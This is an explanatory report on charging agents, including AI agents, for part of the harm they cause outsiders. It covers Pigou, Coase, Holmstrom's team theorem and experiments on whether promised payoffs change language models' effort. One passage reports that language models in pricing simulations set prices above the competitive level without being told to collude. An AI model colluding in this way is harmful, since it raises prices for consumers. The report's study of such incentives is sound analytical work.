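# Incentive design when agents bear only part of the harm they cause

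## What does it mean for an agent to bear only part of the harm it causes?

Incentive design is the part of economics and game theory that studies how payments, charges and other consequences affect what agents do. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as an employee, a company, or software that acts on someone's behalf. The agent decides how carefully to work and usually receives a good part of the gain, while some of the damage from bad work falls on people who had no say in it. Much of the field deals with this mismatch. Economists call such damage an externality, meaning an effect of an action on someone who did not choose it and is neither paid nor charged for it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll, but this report is mostly about harms.

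The mismatch is harder to analyse when several agents produce something together, because both the gain and the harm have to be divided. Three numbers describe the division. The harm share, ρ, is the fraction of the expected harm that a given agent bears. The surplus share, θ, is the fraction of the joint gain that goes to the agent that started the work; its partner gets the rest. The reputation weight, w, is how much a change in an agent's reputation score affects its payoff.

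### A coder, a reviewer and their users

Suppose that a coder writes a change to a program, a reviewer approves it, and the two ship it to users. The change is either good or defective, and neither agent knows which when they ship. Call the probability that it is good its soundness, p. A good change brings the two agents 2 units of value between them. A defective one costs them 1 unit, say in repairs. Their surplus, which is the expected gain before anyone counts harm to outsiders, is therefore

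S = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

A defective change also costs the users 2 units, say in lost data. The expected harm to them is

E = 2(1 − p).

The users have no contract with either agent, and for simplicity the example leaves out any benefit they get from a good change.

An agent's payoff then has four parts. The agent receives its share of S. It pays its harm share times E. It gains or loses w times the change in its reputation score. And it pays or receives any side payment, a transfer between the two agents that leaves the work itself as it was. With 1 for the coder, 2 for the reviewer, r for a change in reputation and t for a side payment from coder to reviewer:

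coder's payoff = θS − ρ₁E + wr₁ − t

reviewer's payoff = (1 − θ)S − ρ₂E + wr₂ + t

The formula and its numbers come from *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026), which uses the formula in a simulation of interacting AI agents. The full formula also subtracts taxes, audit penalties and similar costs from each payoff, which are zero here.

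Suppose a change has soundness 0.8, the agents split the surplus evenly (θ = 0.5), and each has a harm share of 0.3. Then S = 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, and E = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Each agent receives 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 and bears 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the harm. With no reputation change and no side payment, each ends up with 0.58. If the approval raised the reviewer's reputation score by 0.1, then at w = 1 the reviewer would have 0.68. If instead the coder made a side payment of 0.1 to the reviewer, the coder would have 0.48 and the reviewer 0.68. The users' expected loss is 0.4 in all three cases.

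The charge of 0.12 is the average an agent would pay if it were billed 0.6 only when the change turned out defective, which happens one time in five. A defect destroys 3 units, 1 belonging to the agents and 2 to the users. The coder loses 0.5 through its half of the surplus and pays 0.6 towards the users' loss, for a total of 1.1, and the reviewer loses the same. Together they bear 2.2 of the 3 units, leaving 0.8 that neither pays for. At ρ = 0, where agents pay for none of the harm to outsiders, each would still lose 0.5 from a defect, so it would have some reason to avoid defects, but less than the damage warrants.

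### Total welfare and measured welfare

Total welfare, S − E, is the surplus minus all the harm, counted once no matter who bears it. In this example it equals 5p − 3. Measured welfare is the sum of the agents' own payoffs. At p = 0.8, total welfare is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. If each agent bears a 0.3 share of the harm, measured welfare is 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16. The difference of 0.16 is the expected harm that neither agent bears.

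The general relation follows from adding the two payoffs. The side payment cancels, the two surplus shares add up to S, and if reputations do not change,

measured welfare − total welfare = (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)E.

So as long as there is any chance of a defect, the two figures agree only when the harm shares sum to 1. For the change with soundness 0.8:

| Harm share of each agent | Payoff of each agent | Measured welfare | Total welfare |
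|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the last row both agents pay for the whole harm, so measured welfare counts it twice. Measured welfare falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom, although the software, the surplus and the damage to users are the same in every row. So a drop in the agents' summed payoffs is not evidence that a higher harm share has made things worse. The agents' payments go to someone, perhaps to the users as compensation or to a treasury as a fine, and measured welfare leaves out what the recipient gains.

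The opposite error, mistaking a loss for a gain, is more dangerous. Suppose the soundness is 0.5 and both harm shares are 0. The surplus is 0.5 and each agent earns 0.25, so adding up the agents' payoffs gives a gain of 0.5. But the users expect to lose 1, so total welfare is −0.5. Reputation can widen the gap further, since a better score for the reviewer raises measured welfare without reducing the users' loss.

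When agents' shares of a harm sum to 1, all of the harm is assigned, but each agent may still take too little care. An agent that bears half the harm has only half as much reason to avoid it as one that bears all of it.

### The agent, its partner and outsiders

Careless work can hurt the careless agent, its partner, and the users. A coder who skips the tests may have to spend the evening on repairs, but nobody needs to design an incentive against that harm if the coder foresees it. The coder's partner, the reviewer, has to read through untested code and bears half of the one unit that the agents themselves lose when the code fails. The reviewer can refuse the work or ask for a side payment before accepting it, but the users can't do either because they aren't part of the deal.

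In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou compared an investment's private net product, which is its return to the investor, with its social net product, which is its return to everyone, including outsiders. Self-interest leads people to move their resources to wherever the private return is highest. When private and social returns differ, this no longer maximizes the nation's income.

One of Pigou's cases is a farm tenant near the end of a lease who takes so much out of the soil that the yield suffers for years. The landlord bears that loss but is also a party to the lease, so the two can write penalties for damage, or compensation for improvements, into the contract. Pigou traces several attempts in British and Irish law to get such terms right. The terms could narrow the gap between the harm the tenant causes and the harm the tenant bears, but none of the attempts closed it entirely.

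In the other class of cases, a person A, while serving B for payment, incidentally damages others who cannot enforce compensation. Pigou gives the example of a landholder who preserves game and whose rabbits then overrun the neighbouring land. If the neighbour is his tenant or landlord, they can settle the matter through the rent. Otherwise the neighbour bears the loss. The damage may be identical in both cases, and the only difference is whether the neighbour has a contract through which to raise the matter.

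Pigou concluded that no change in the contract between A and B can remove this kind of divergence, because the harm falls on people outside the contract. For example, with p = 0.5 and no charge for harm, the coder and the reviewer can negotiate over θ and side payments until both are content, but the users' expected loss will still be 1. Making it easier for the two to agree on terms also makes them more likely to ship.

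### Charging for the harm, or bargaining over it

Pigou's remedy was for the state to impose what he called "extraordinary restraints", most obviously taxes. He pointed to special taxes on alcohol, and to the British petrol duty and motor-car licence, whose proceeds went to repair the roads that cars wore out. Such a charge raises ρ in the payoff formula.

The remedy depends on someone being able to estimate the harm and tie the charge to it. Pigou considered a special tax on income from foreign investment but judged it unsatisfactory because he thought only some of those investments injured the country at large. A flat fee on every software change would have the same fault. It would discourage shipping, but the fee would be the same for tested and untested changes, so it would give no one a reason to test. The charge ρE, by contrast, falls as soundness rises.

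*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) is the best-known challenge to this approach. Coase argued that because restraining A to protect B harms A, economists should ask how to avoid the more serious harm, rather than how to restrain A. He also argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the better outcome themselves, whoever the law holds liable.

Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, and a ton is worth $1, so the third steer adds $3 of damage a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays the farmer $3 for that damage. If he is not liable, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to keep two steers instead of three, which he gives up by keeping the third. Either way the third steer costs him $3, and he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than that plus his other costs.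 The liability rule therefore affects who ends up richer, but not the size of the herd.

The same reasoning works for the software change if we suppose that the users can bargain as a single person. At soundness 0.8, the surplus is 1.4 and the harm is 0.4. If the users have a right to be free of the harm, the agents can buy their consent for anything between 0.4 and 1.4. If the agents have a right to ship, the users would pay at most 0.4 to stop them, which is less than the 1.4 the agents would give up. The change ships in both cases. At soundness 0.5, the surplus is 0.5 and the harm is 1. Agents who need the users' consent can't offer enough to get it, and if they have the right to ship, the users can pay them between 0.5 and 1 to hold the change back. The change therefore doesn't ship, whichever side has the right. At both levels of soundness, bargaining leads to the outcome with higher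 total welfare.

Coase's argument requires the law to settle first who holds which right, since otherwise there is nothing definite to trade. It also requires trading to be free of cost, which he called a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If 10,000 users share an expected harm of 1, each stands to lose 0.0001 and would be foolish to spend more than that on negotiation.

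*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies the point to firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce demand for every other firm's products. Workers could bargain with their own employer for severance pay, which would slow automation there. But that bargain would not account for the loss to other firms, just as a deal between coder and reviewer would not account for the users' loss. The firms could in principle bargain with one another, but the agreement would need all of them, and each would gain by breaking it.

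Coase discussed several alternatives to market bargaining, so his work is not a general case for leaving harm to the market. A single firm can take over all the rights concerned and replace bargaining with a manager's decision, as would happen if the coder, the reviewer and the users all worked for one company. The government can also regulate. Coase thought that economists tended to overestimate regulation, since officials are fallible and open to political pressure, but that it was likely to help where a large number of people are affected, as with smoke. Doing nothing was sometimes best, when every remedy cost more than the harm. Software that goes out to thousands of strangers is much more like the smoke than the cattle, so the case for a charge is strong there, but only to the extent that someone can estimate E.

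### What a payoff is for a person, a learner and a language model

All of this assumes that an agent acts on its payoff. For a person, the payoff is usually money, and the assumption is fair, though rough. For example, a coder who must pay 0.6 for each defect has a reason to spend time on tests.

For a program that learns by trial and error, the payoff is the reward, a number that its training procedure uses to adjust its behaviour. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) models a principal, such as an insurer, and an agent, such as its client, who both learn as they go. The agent's actions affect the principal's reward as well as its own. The principal can offer transfers, which add to the agent's reward for particular actions and come out of the principal's. It first learns which transfers change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer the agent. Helou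 shows that the average welfare loss, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks towards zero over time if the agent learns reasonably well and explores enough. He also describes earlier work that recovers a version of Coase's result for pairs of learners, who may never reach the best outcome without property rights but can reach it with suitable transfers. Transfers work because they are part of what the agent learns from, so a charge that someone only records in a ledger after training has ended would not have this effect.

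An operator can tell a language model in its prompt that it will lose 0.6 points for a defect, but this doesn't change the model's parameters, and the model gains nothing from the points. Whether the statement changes the model's work has to be tested. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. They then gave the models writing tasks, including reports on technical incidents, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Other models judged the texts without seeing the promise. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after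 a direct appeal to do the task well won 76.8% of the time, so the models could produce better work, but the promise did not lead them to do so.

Offers of money have done no better. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and a verbal offer of pay made no detectable difference. Some tasks, such as adding three numbers, were so easy that every model could already do them, but others, such as small Sudoku puzzles, left plenty of room to improve. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt about money raised the pre-task motivation reported by one small model, Mistral 7B, from about 81 to 85, while its average performance score fell from 5.11 to 5.01.

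These experiments tested effort, but a payoff could still affect which action a model picks. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, cites work in which language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Simpler algorithms that learn from reward had done the same earlier. Profit may matter there because earning it is the pricing agent's task. A deduction for harm to strangers, added to a coding task, could work like the profit or like the sponsor's promise, and neither set of experiments shows which.

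Payoffs can also change a group of agents without changing their underlying models. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), all agents run on the same frozen language model but differ in prompt, bid and accumulated wealth. Agents receive credit within an episode, and the population changes between episodes.

The money matters most directly to whoever runs the model. Belotti and colleagues calculated that an operator paid $0.25 per correct answer would make a profit of $2.66 to $3.92 on 20 attempts at a task, depending on the model, and could raise accuracy from 82.5% to 93.1% by picking the best model for each task. An operator who had to pay for shipped defects could similarly take more care by switching to a more reliable reviewer, paying for another round of tests, or turning the job down.

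## How does a partial share of the harm change what one agent does?

An agent that bears part of the harm it causes outsiders can take more care, which raises the soundness of its work, or turn down work that looks too risky. The harm share ρ affects both decisions, but by different amounts. For example, a share that leads a coder to ship exactly the right changes can still give the coder only half the incentive it should to test them.

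### Care and acceptance

In the example of the coder, the reviewer and their users, total welfare is 5p − 3, so one more unit of soundness adds 5, of which 3 goes to the two agents' surplus and 2 to the users. Soundness only runs from 0 to 1, so actual improvements are fractions of a unit. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, for instance, adds 0.5 to total welfare.

With no reputation change and no side payment, the coder's payoff is

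θ(3p − 1) − 2ρ(1 − p) = (3θ + 2ρ)p − (θ + 2ρ).

The coder gains 3θ + 2ρ from one more unit of soundness, or 1.5 + 2ρ if the agents split the surplus evenly. With an even split, a coder who bears none of the harm (ρ = 0) gains 1.5, which is 30% of the improvement's total value of 5 to everyone. The coder's gain rises to 50% of that value at a harm share of 0.5 and 70% at a harm share of 1.

Even a coder who pays for all of the users' losses has too little reason to take care, because half of the surplus goes to the reviewer. At θ = 0.5, the harm share would have to be 1.75 to make up the difference, so the coder would pay 1.75 times the users' losses. A coder who worked alone, kept the whole surplus and paid for all of the harm would have exactly the right incentive.

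The acceptance threshold is the soundness at which the payoff is zero:

p = (θ + 2ρ) / (3θ + 2ρ).

With an even split, the threshold is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 if the agent bears none of the harm, 1.5/2.5 = 0.60 if it bears half, and 2.5/3.5 = 0.71 if it bears all of it. Total welfare is zero at p = 0.60, so that is the right threshold.

| Harm share (with θ = 0.5) | Gain to the agent from one unit of soundness | Fraction of the right incentive for care | Acceptance threshold |
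|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 30% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 70% | 0.71 |
| *Right for everyone together* | *5* | *100%* | *0.60* |

The threshold in the second row is right because the harm share there equals the surplus share. When ρ = θ, the payoff simplifies to θ(5p − 3), which is total welfare multiplied by θ. Multiplying by one half does not change the sign, so the coder ships whenever shipping raises total welfare. But it halves what the coder gains from each improvement.

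Raising the harm share from 0.5 to 1 gives the coder more reason to test, but it also makes the coder refuse some changes that are worth shipping. A change with soundness 0.65 would add 0.25 to total welfare, yet the coder would expect to lose 0.225 on it. At a harm share of 0, the coder ships some changes that reduce total welfare. The coder expects to gain 0.1 from a change with soundness 0.4, while total welfare falls by 1. With an even split, no harm share between 0 and 1 leads the coder to make both the testing and the shipping decisions correctly.

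### How much care a partial incentive buys

Halving an agent's incentive doesn't necessarily halve the benefit. Suppose a change starts at soundness 0.7, and raising its soundness by e takes the coder time worth 12.5e². The first tests take little time, and each further improvement takes more than the last. The improvement is worth 5e to everyone together, so the net gain is 5e − 12.5e². This is largest at e = 0.2, where soundness reaches 0.9. The improvement is then worth 1 and the testing time 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

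A coder who faces only a fraction a of the right incentive maximizes 5ae − 12.5e² instead, and chooses e = 0.2a. Putting this into the formula for everyone's gain yields

a − 0.5a² = 0.5 × [1 − (1 − a)²].

So the coder achieves a fraction 1 − (1 − a)² of the possible gain, which is 51% at a harm share of 0, 75% at 0.5, and 91% at 1. The first tenth of the right incentive adds 19% of the gain and the last tenth only 1%. This is because a coder with a slightly weak incentive skips only the tests whose benefit barely exceeds their cost, while a coder with almost no incentive also skips tests whose benefit far exceeds their cost. The result depends on the cost rising with the square of the improvement, but not on the number 12.5.

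The cost of testing also affects which changes are worth accepting. If a change starts at soundness 0.50, the best amount of testing raises it to 0.70, where total welfare is 0.5 and just covers the testing cost of 0.5. Changes that start above 0.50 are therefore worth fixing and shipping. A coder with a harm share of 0.5 would raise a change's soundness by only 0.1, at a cost of 0.125, and would find this worthwhile only if the change started above 0.55. The coder bears the full cost of the tests but receives half of their benefit, so the threshold that was right for finished work is a little too strict for work that still needs fixing.

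Often the coder's only choice is whether to run a test suite. Suppose the suite raises soundness from 0.7 to 0.9 and costs the coder 0.5. It is worth 1 to everyone combined and 0.3 + 0.4ρ to the coder, who runs it only if the harm share ρ is at least 0.5. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.4, or from 0.6 to 1, therefore doesn't change the coder's choice. In an experiment that tested only harm shares of 0.1 and 0.4, even a coder who calculated perfectly would show no response to the charge.

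Across many coders, the individual steps average out to a smooth response. If their costs for the same suite are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the proportion that runs it equals the harm share a, and together they again secure 1 − (1 − a)² of the possible gain. A regulator who adjusts one harm share for thousands of firms can therefore expect their behavior to change gradually, while an operator who adjusts it for a single agent may see no response and then a sudden change.

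### Lenders who sold their loans

A bank that keeps a mortgage has a reason to check the borrower's income, because it loses money if the borrower defaults. If it sells the mortgage to investors, it passes most of that loss on to them and has less reason to check. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) compares subprime loans to American borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620, because lenders could sell loans more easily at scores of 620 or higher. These borrowers are nearly alike, and those above 620 should default slightly less often. But among loans with little documentation of income, those just above 620 defaulted more often. The paper concludes that lenders had screened them less carefully because they expected to sell them.

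Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argued instead that lenders took the 620 cutoff from the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, and examined applicants below it more closely whether or not they meant to sell the loan. If so, a difference in screening still caused the jump in defaults, but selling the loans did not cause that difference. The jump is therefore weak evidence about how a lender's share of the losses affects its screening, because it could appear even if lenders bore the same share above and below 620.

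After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators required firms that package loans into securities to keep, with some exemptions, at least 5% of the credit risk. If a firm keeps 5% of every loss and has no other reason to screen, the formula above implies that it secures 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of the possible gain from careful screening. The rule also lets a firm keep the slice that absorbs the first losses. The firm then bears all losses until the slice is used up and none after that. Its incentive to screen is strong as long as losses stay small, but an average harm share of 5% would not show this.

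### The selfishness level of a game

So far the coder's best choice has not depended on anyone else's. When it does, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The best outcome for the group may not be a Nash equilibrium. To measure how far it is from being one, Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some best outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium.

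The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. Suppose two programmers each decide whether to document their code, which takes the writer one hour and saves the other programmer two. If both do it, each saves one hour overall. If neither does, neither saves or loses any time. If only one does, that programmer loses one hour and the other saves two. Whatever the other does, each programmer is better off by one hour for not writing documentation, so neither writes any, although both would prefer that both did.

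Each programmer now also receives α times the group's total payoff. If both write documentation, each gets 1 + 2α. If one stops while the other continues, the total falls from 2 to 1, and the one who stops gets 2 + α. Both writing documentation is stable if 1 + 2α is at least 2 + α, which means α must be at least 1. The selfishness level is therefore 1, so each programmer has to receive an amount equal to the group's whole payoff on top of their own.

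Apt and Schäfer point out that a designer can scale these payoffs down without changing anyone's choices. In this game, each programmer would receive a third of their own original payoff plus a third of the original total. The payments would then add up to the original total in every outcome, so the designer would spend nothing extra.

In general, the selfishness level depends on how much a player gains by departing from the best outcome, divided by how much the group loses. If the coder's harm share is 0, skipping the test suite saves the coder 0.5 but forgoes 0.3 in surplus, for a net gain of 0.2. The group as a whole loses 1 and saves 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5. The selfishness level is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, provided that the group total includes the users, who count as players even though they make no choices.

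Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In one version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction x of a shared resource and receives x(1 − t), where t is the total fraction that everyone takes. The group's total payoff is highest at t = 0.5. Suppose two players take 0.25 each and one of them raises this to 0.26. That player gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24. If the player takes only 0.251, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so no finite share of the group's total payoff, added to each player's own payoff, makes the best outcome stable.

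A coder who can adjust the amount of testing smoothly has an infinite selfishness level for the same reason. At the ideal amount, skipping one tiny test benefits the coder and leaves the group almost no worse off. Yet the coder with 30% of the right incentive secured 51% of the possible gain. An infinite level means that the best outcome is never exactly stable, but this matters little if agents can be persuaded to come close to it. The selfishness level is more useful for yes-or-no choices, where agents can't come close.

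### What people do when they receive part of a shared gain

People face a similar choice in public-goods experiments. Each participant receives tokens and divides them between a private account, which pays only the participant, and a group account, which pays every member equally. The private return to contributing, which economists call the marginal per capita return, is what a participant gets back from the group account for each cent given up in the private one. At a private return of 0.3 in a group of ten, a participant who contributes a cent loses 0.7 cents on net, while the group account pays out 3 cents in total.

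A participant who cares only about money should contribute nothing as long as the private return is below 1. If people followed this rule, raising the return from 0.3 to 0.75 would not change their contributions.

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) varied the private return and group size separately, using groups of 4 and 10. People contributed more when the private return was higher. Larger groups contributed less if the private return fell as the group grew, but Isaac and Walker found no evidence that size alone reduced contributions.

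Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the test to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, each with ten rounds. Paying a hundred people at a time in cash would have been costly, so in 77 experiments the students earned up to three points towards their final course grade, and the rounds took place over several weeks. The other ten paid cash and took a single session. In the longer experiments, when a student missed a round, the software put all their tokens into the private account, which biased the results towards selfishness.

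According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10 when the private return was 0.3, but group size had no significant effect when the return was 0.75. Many economists had expected larger groups to do worse.

The selfishness level fits this pattern surprisingly well. For a public-goods game with n players and a private return m, the formula of Apt and Schäfer becomes (1 − m)/(mn − 1), which gives the following values for the groups that Isaac and colleagues studied:

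| Group size | Selfishness level at a private return of 0.30 | Selfishness level at a private return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

At a private return of 0.3, a student in a group of 4 would have to care a great deal about the others to contribute. In a group of 100, caring very slightly would be enough, because each token does much more good in total. At 0.75, even a student in a group of 4 would need to care only a little, so a larger group makes little difference. This doesn't prove that the students reasoned this way. They received no share of the total payoff, so the comparison can explain their choices only if they already cared somewhat about the others.

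The experiments support the idea that people respond gradually to a larger private share, even when money alone would give them no reason to respond. They are less informative about harm to strangers. The students' contributions went to members of their own group, who could return the favour in the next round, but the users of a defective program can't reward the coder for testing it.

### When partial concern makes the outcome worse

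A finite selfishness level guarantees only that the best outcome can be stable. A bad outcome may be stable too, and concern for others can make it more stable. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) studied players who minimize (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the total cost. Here α runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for one who cares only about the total. The researchers measured the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost.

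In one of their examples, four software teams share an old testing service that costs 8 a year, so each pays 2. A new service would do the same job for 1 a year, also split among its users. A team that switches alone would pay 1 instead of 2, but the other three would still have to pay 8 for the old service, so the total would rise from 8 to 9. With α = 0.5, a team gives half weight to its own cost and half to the total cost. Staying comes to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, and switching comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. Because the two are equal, no team has a reason to switch, and the group pays 8 a year when it could pay 1.

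If the teams were selfish, one would switch to the new service to save 1. The others would then pay more for the old service and switch too, until all four shared the new one. The bad outcome is stable for selfish teams only if the old service costs no more than 4. Chen and colleagues proved that for n players with the same α, the worst ratio in such cost-sharing games is n/(1 − α). For four players, this is 4 if they are selfish and 8 at α = 0.5, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

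The teams' concern does harm here because they decide one at a time. If all four switched, the total would fall from 8 to 1, but a single team switching alone raises it, so a team that cares about the total holds back. Their concern would help if they could agree to move together, and it also helps if they start from a good outcome. Chen and colleagues' bound for the best equilibrium falls as α rises, from 2.08 times the minimum total to 1.54 in a game with four players.

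The effect on the worst equilibrium depends on the type of game. When players choose among routes that slow down in proportion to traffic, the worst ratio rises from 2.5 to 3 as α goes from 0 to 1. In a class of games where players choose overlapping sets of resources and want to maximize what they cover between them, the ratio stays at 2 whatever α is. When each player picks one machine from the same list, and the machines slow down as more players use them, the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1. These ratios are upper limits, and a typical game may be well below them.

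Concern for others can also make congestion worse when only some drivers have it. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, analysed road networks in which some drivers care only about total congestion and the rest only about their own travel time. The altruists may avoid a crowded road for the benefit of others, and selfish drivers may then fill the space they leave. In the class of networks studied, the possible harm was greatest when exactly half of the traffic was altruistic, and it vanished as the proportion approached 0 or 1. The harm is not inevitable, and Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, looked for the conditions under which altruists are certain to reduce congestion.

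Charging an agent for harm to outsiders affects its choices in much the same way as partial concern for those outsiders. If the agent can reduce the harm by itself, as the coder can by testing, it takes more care when it bears a larger share of that harm. But if the harm decreases only when several agents change course together, charging each for the immediate effect of its own move can keep them all from changing.

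### Who takes the risky work

Harm shares often differ between agents, and risky work then goes to whoever bears the smallest share. Suppose the coder bears none of the harm and can choose among three reviewers, whose harm shares are 0, 0.5 and 1. For a change with soundness 0.5, the second and third reviewers expect a loss and refuse. The first expects a gain and approves the change, although this lowers total welfare. If the first reviewer has time for every change, everything with a soundness above 0.33 ships. The reviewers would accept the right changes if each had the average harm share of 0.5, but here the average doesn't affect which changes ship.

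Something similar could happen in markets where traders differ in how much they care about outsiders. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) tested this in the laboratory and found that a different mechanism caused most of the harm. Five buyers and five sellers traded units of a fictitious good. Each trade earned the buyer and seller money but cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades earned the pair more than €1.50 between them. Later trades earned less, and the last fifth of trades earned only €0.20 each.

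In the first market, each trader could trade one unit. The second market was three times as large, and each trader could trade three units. In both, a trader who refused to trade reduced the number of units the market could exchange. The third market was as large as the second, but any trader could trade all 15 units, so someone else could always take a refused trade. With 100 participants in each type of market, trade reached 75.5% of the purely selfish level in the first, 78.3% in the second, and 99% in the third.

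Before trading, participants stated how much money they would want in exchange for cancelling a donation. Their answers averaged €1.42 but varied widely. Of the traders who cared more than the median about the donation, 72% still tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 94% of those who cared less. This suggests that the least concerned traders had not taken over the third market, because the others should then have dropped out as profits shrank.

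Ziegler and colleagues then formed groups from people close to the median, so that nobody was unusually unconcerned. These groups traded about as much as the mixed ones. The researchers concluded that traders had relied on "replacement logic", the reasoning that someone else will make the trade if they don't, so refusing saves nothing. Traders who expected more of the others to be active were also more likely to trade. This shows that replacement reasoning is enough to remove the effect of people's concern. It is weaker evidence that selection is harmless, because trade in these markets was already close to its maximum and selection could hardly have raised it.

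Traders in all three markets still rated cancelling donations as somewhat inappropriate on average, and to about the same degree, but they became less likely to act on that view. Some of this change lasted after the market ended. When participants from the two larger markets faced the original question again, they asked for about €0.20 less per donation than before, compared with €0.065 less among people who had only repeated the individual task.

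The two mechanisms call for different remedies. An agent's concern about consequences no longer gives it a reason to refuse once it believes that refusing makes no difference. A charge still does, because the agent pays it only if it does the work, whatever others would have done. A reviewer with a harm share of 0.5 loses money by approving a change with soundness 0.5, even if ten other reviewers are waiting to approve it. Replacement reasoning should therefore weaken a charge much less than it weakens conscience. Selection remains a problem for charges, since a single reviewer with a harm share of 0 can still approve what everyone else refuses. Giving every reviewer the same harm share would solve this problem. Limiting how many changes each reviewer may approve would partly solve it, since that reviewer could then approve only some of the bad ones.

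## Can one harm be charged to several agents so that each takes enough care?

So far only the coder could improve the change. Suppose the reviewer can too, by reading the code more closely. A change starts at soundness 0.6, and each agent can raise it by e by spending time worth 25e². A unit of soundness is worth 5 to everyone together, so each agent should keep working until a further unit would take time worth 5, which happens at e = 0.1. Soundness then reaches 0.8 and total welfare, S − E, is 1.0. Each agent spends time worth 0.25, which leaves a net gain of 0.5.

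One way to divide the harm is to give each agent the same share of it as of the surplus. If both shares are one half, both agents accept the right finished changes, as the coder did alone, and together they bear all of the harm. But each gains only 2.5 from a unit of soundness, so each stops at e = 0.05. Soundness reaches 0.7, and the net gain is 0.375, or 75% of what was possible.

The shortfall grows with the number of agents. If n agents split everything equally, each has 1/n of the right incentive. With costs of this shape, they achieve 1 − (1 − 1/n)² of the possible gain, which is 44% for four agents and 19% for ten.

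### Holmstrom's theorem

Dividing the harm differently among the agents does not solve the problem. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied groups in which nobody can observe how hard each member works. He proved that if payments depend only on the joint result and must add up to that result (budget balance), no payment rule makes the best level of effort a Nash equilibrium.

In the proof for a single software change, a good change is worth 2 to everyone together and a defective one costs 3. Any rule based only on the result gives each agent one amount if the change is good and another if it is defective. The difference between these amounts is d₁ for the coder and d₂ for the reviewer. A unit of soundness is worth 5 to everyone together but d₁ to the coder, who therefore takes the right care only if d₁ = 5. Likewise, d₂ has to be 5. But under budget balance the payments total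 2 after a good change and −3 after a defective one, so d₁ + d₂ is 5 rather than the 10 needed for both to take the right care.

When the result can take many values, a rule can also include jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. A jump can deter slacking more strongly than a steady share does, so this case needs a different argument. Border (2004) gives the full argument in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*.

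Suppose the two agents ship so many changes that someone can measure average soundness and base payments on it. If the coder cuts e from 0.10 to 0.09, total welfare per change falls from 1.00 to 0.95, and the coder saves time worth 0.0475. To deter this, the rule must cut the coder's payment by at least 0.0475. But the reviewer could have caused the same fall, and nobody can tell which of them did, so the rule must cut the reviewer's payment by at least the same amount. Total payments must then fall by at least 0.095, when there is only 0.05 less to pay out.

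The same holds for smaller cuts in care. At the best level of care, the time an agent saves through a tiny cut is worth almost as much as the loss it causes. To deter such cuts, each agent's payment has to fall by nearly the full loss, so with n agents the total payments have to fall by nearly n times the loss.

The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to an agent whether the agent is rich or poor. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) showed that the theorem can sometimes fail when agents dislike risk. If the result falls short, the coder and the reviewer could toss a coin, with the loser paying the winner a large sum. The payments still balance, but both agents dread the toss and work to avoid it. In larger groups, a "scapegoat" contract punishes one random member, and a "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one, who receives the whole output.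 Rasmusen proved that the massacre contract works whenever any balanced contract does, because it is the riskiest.

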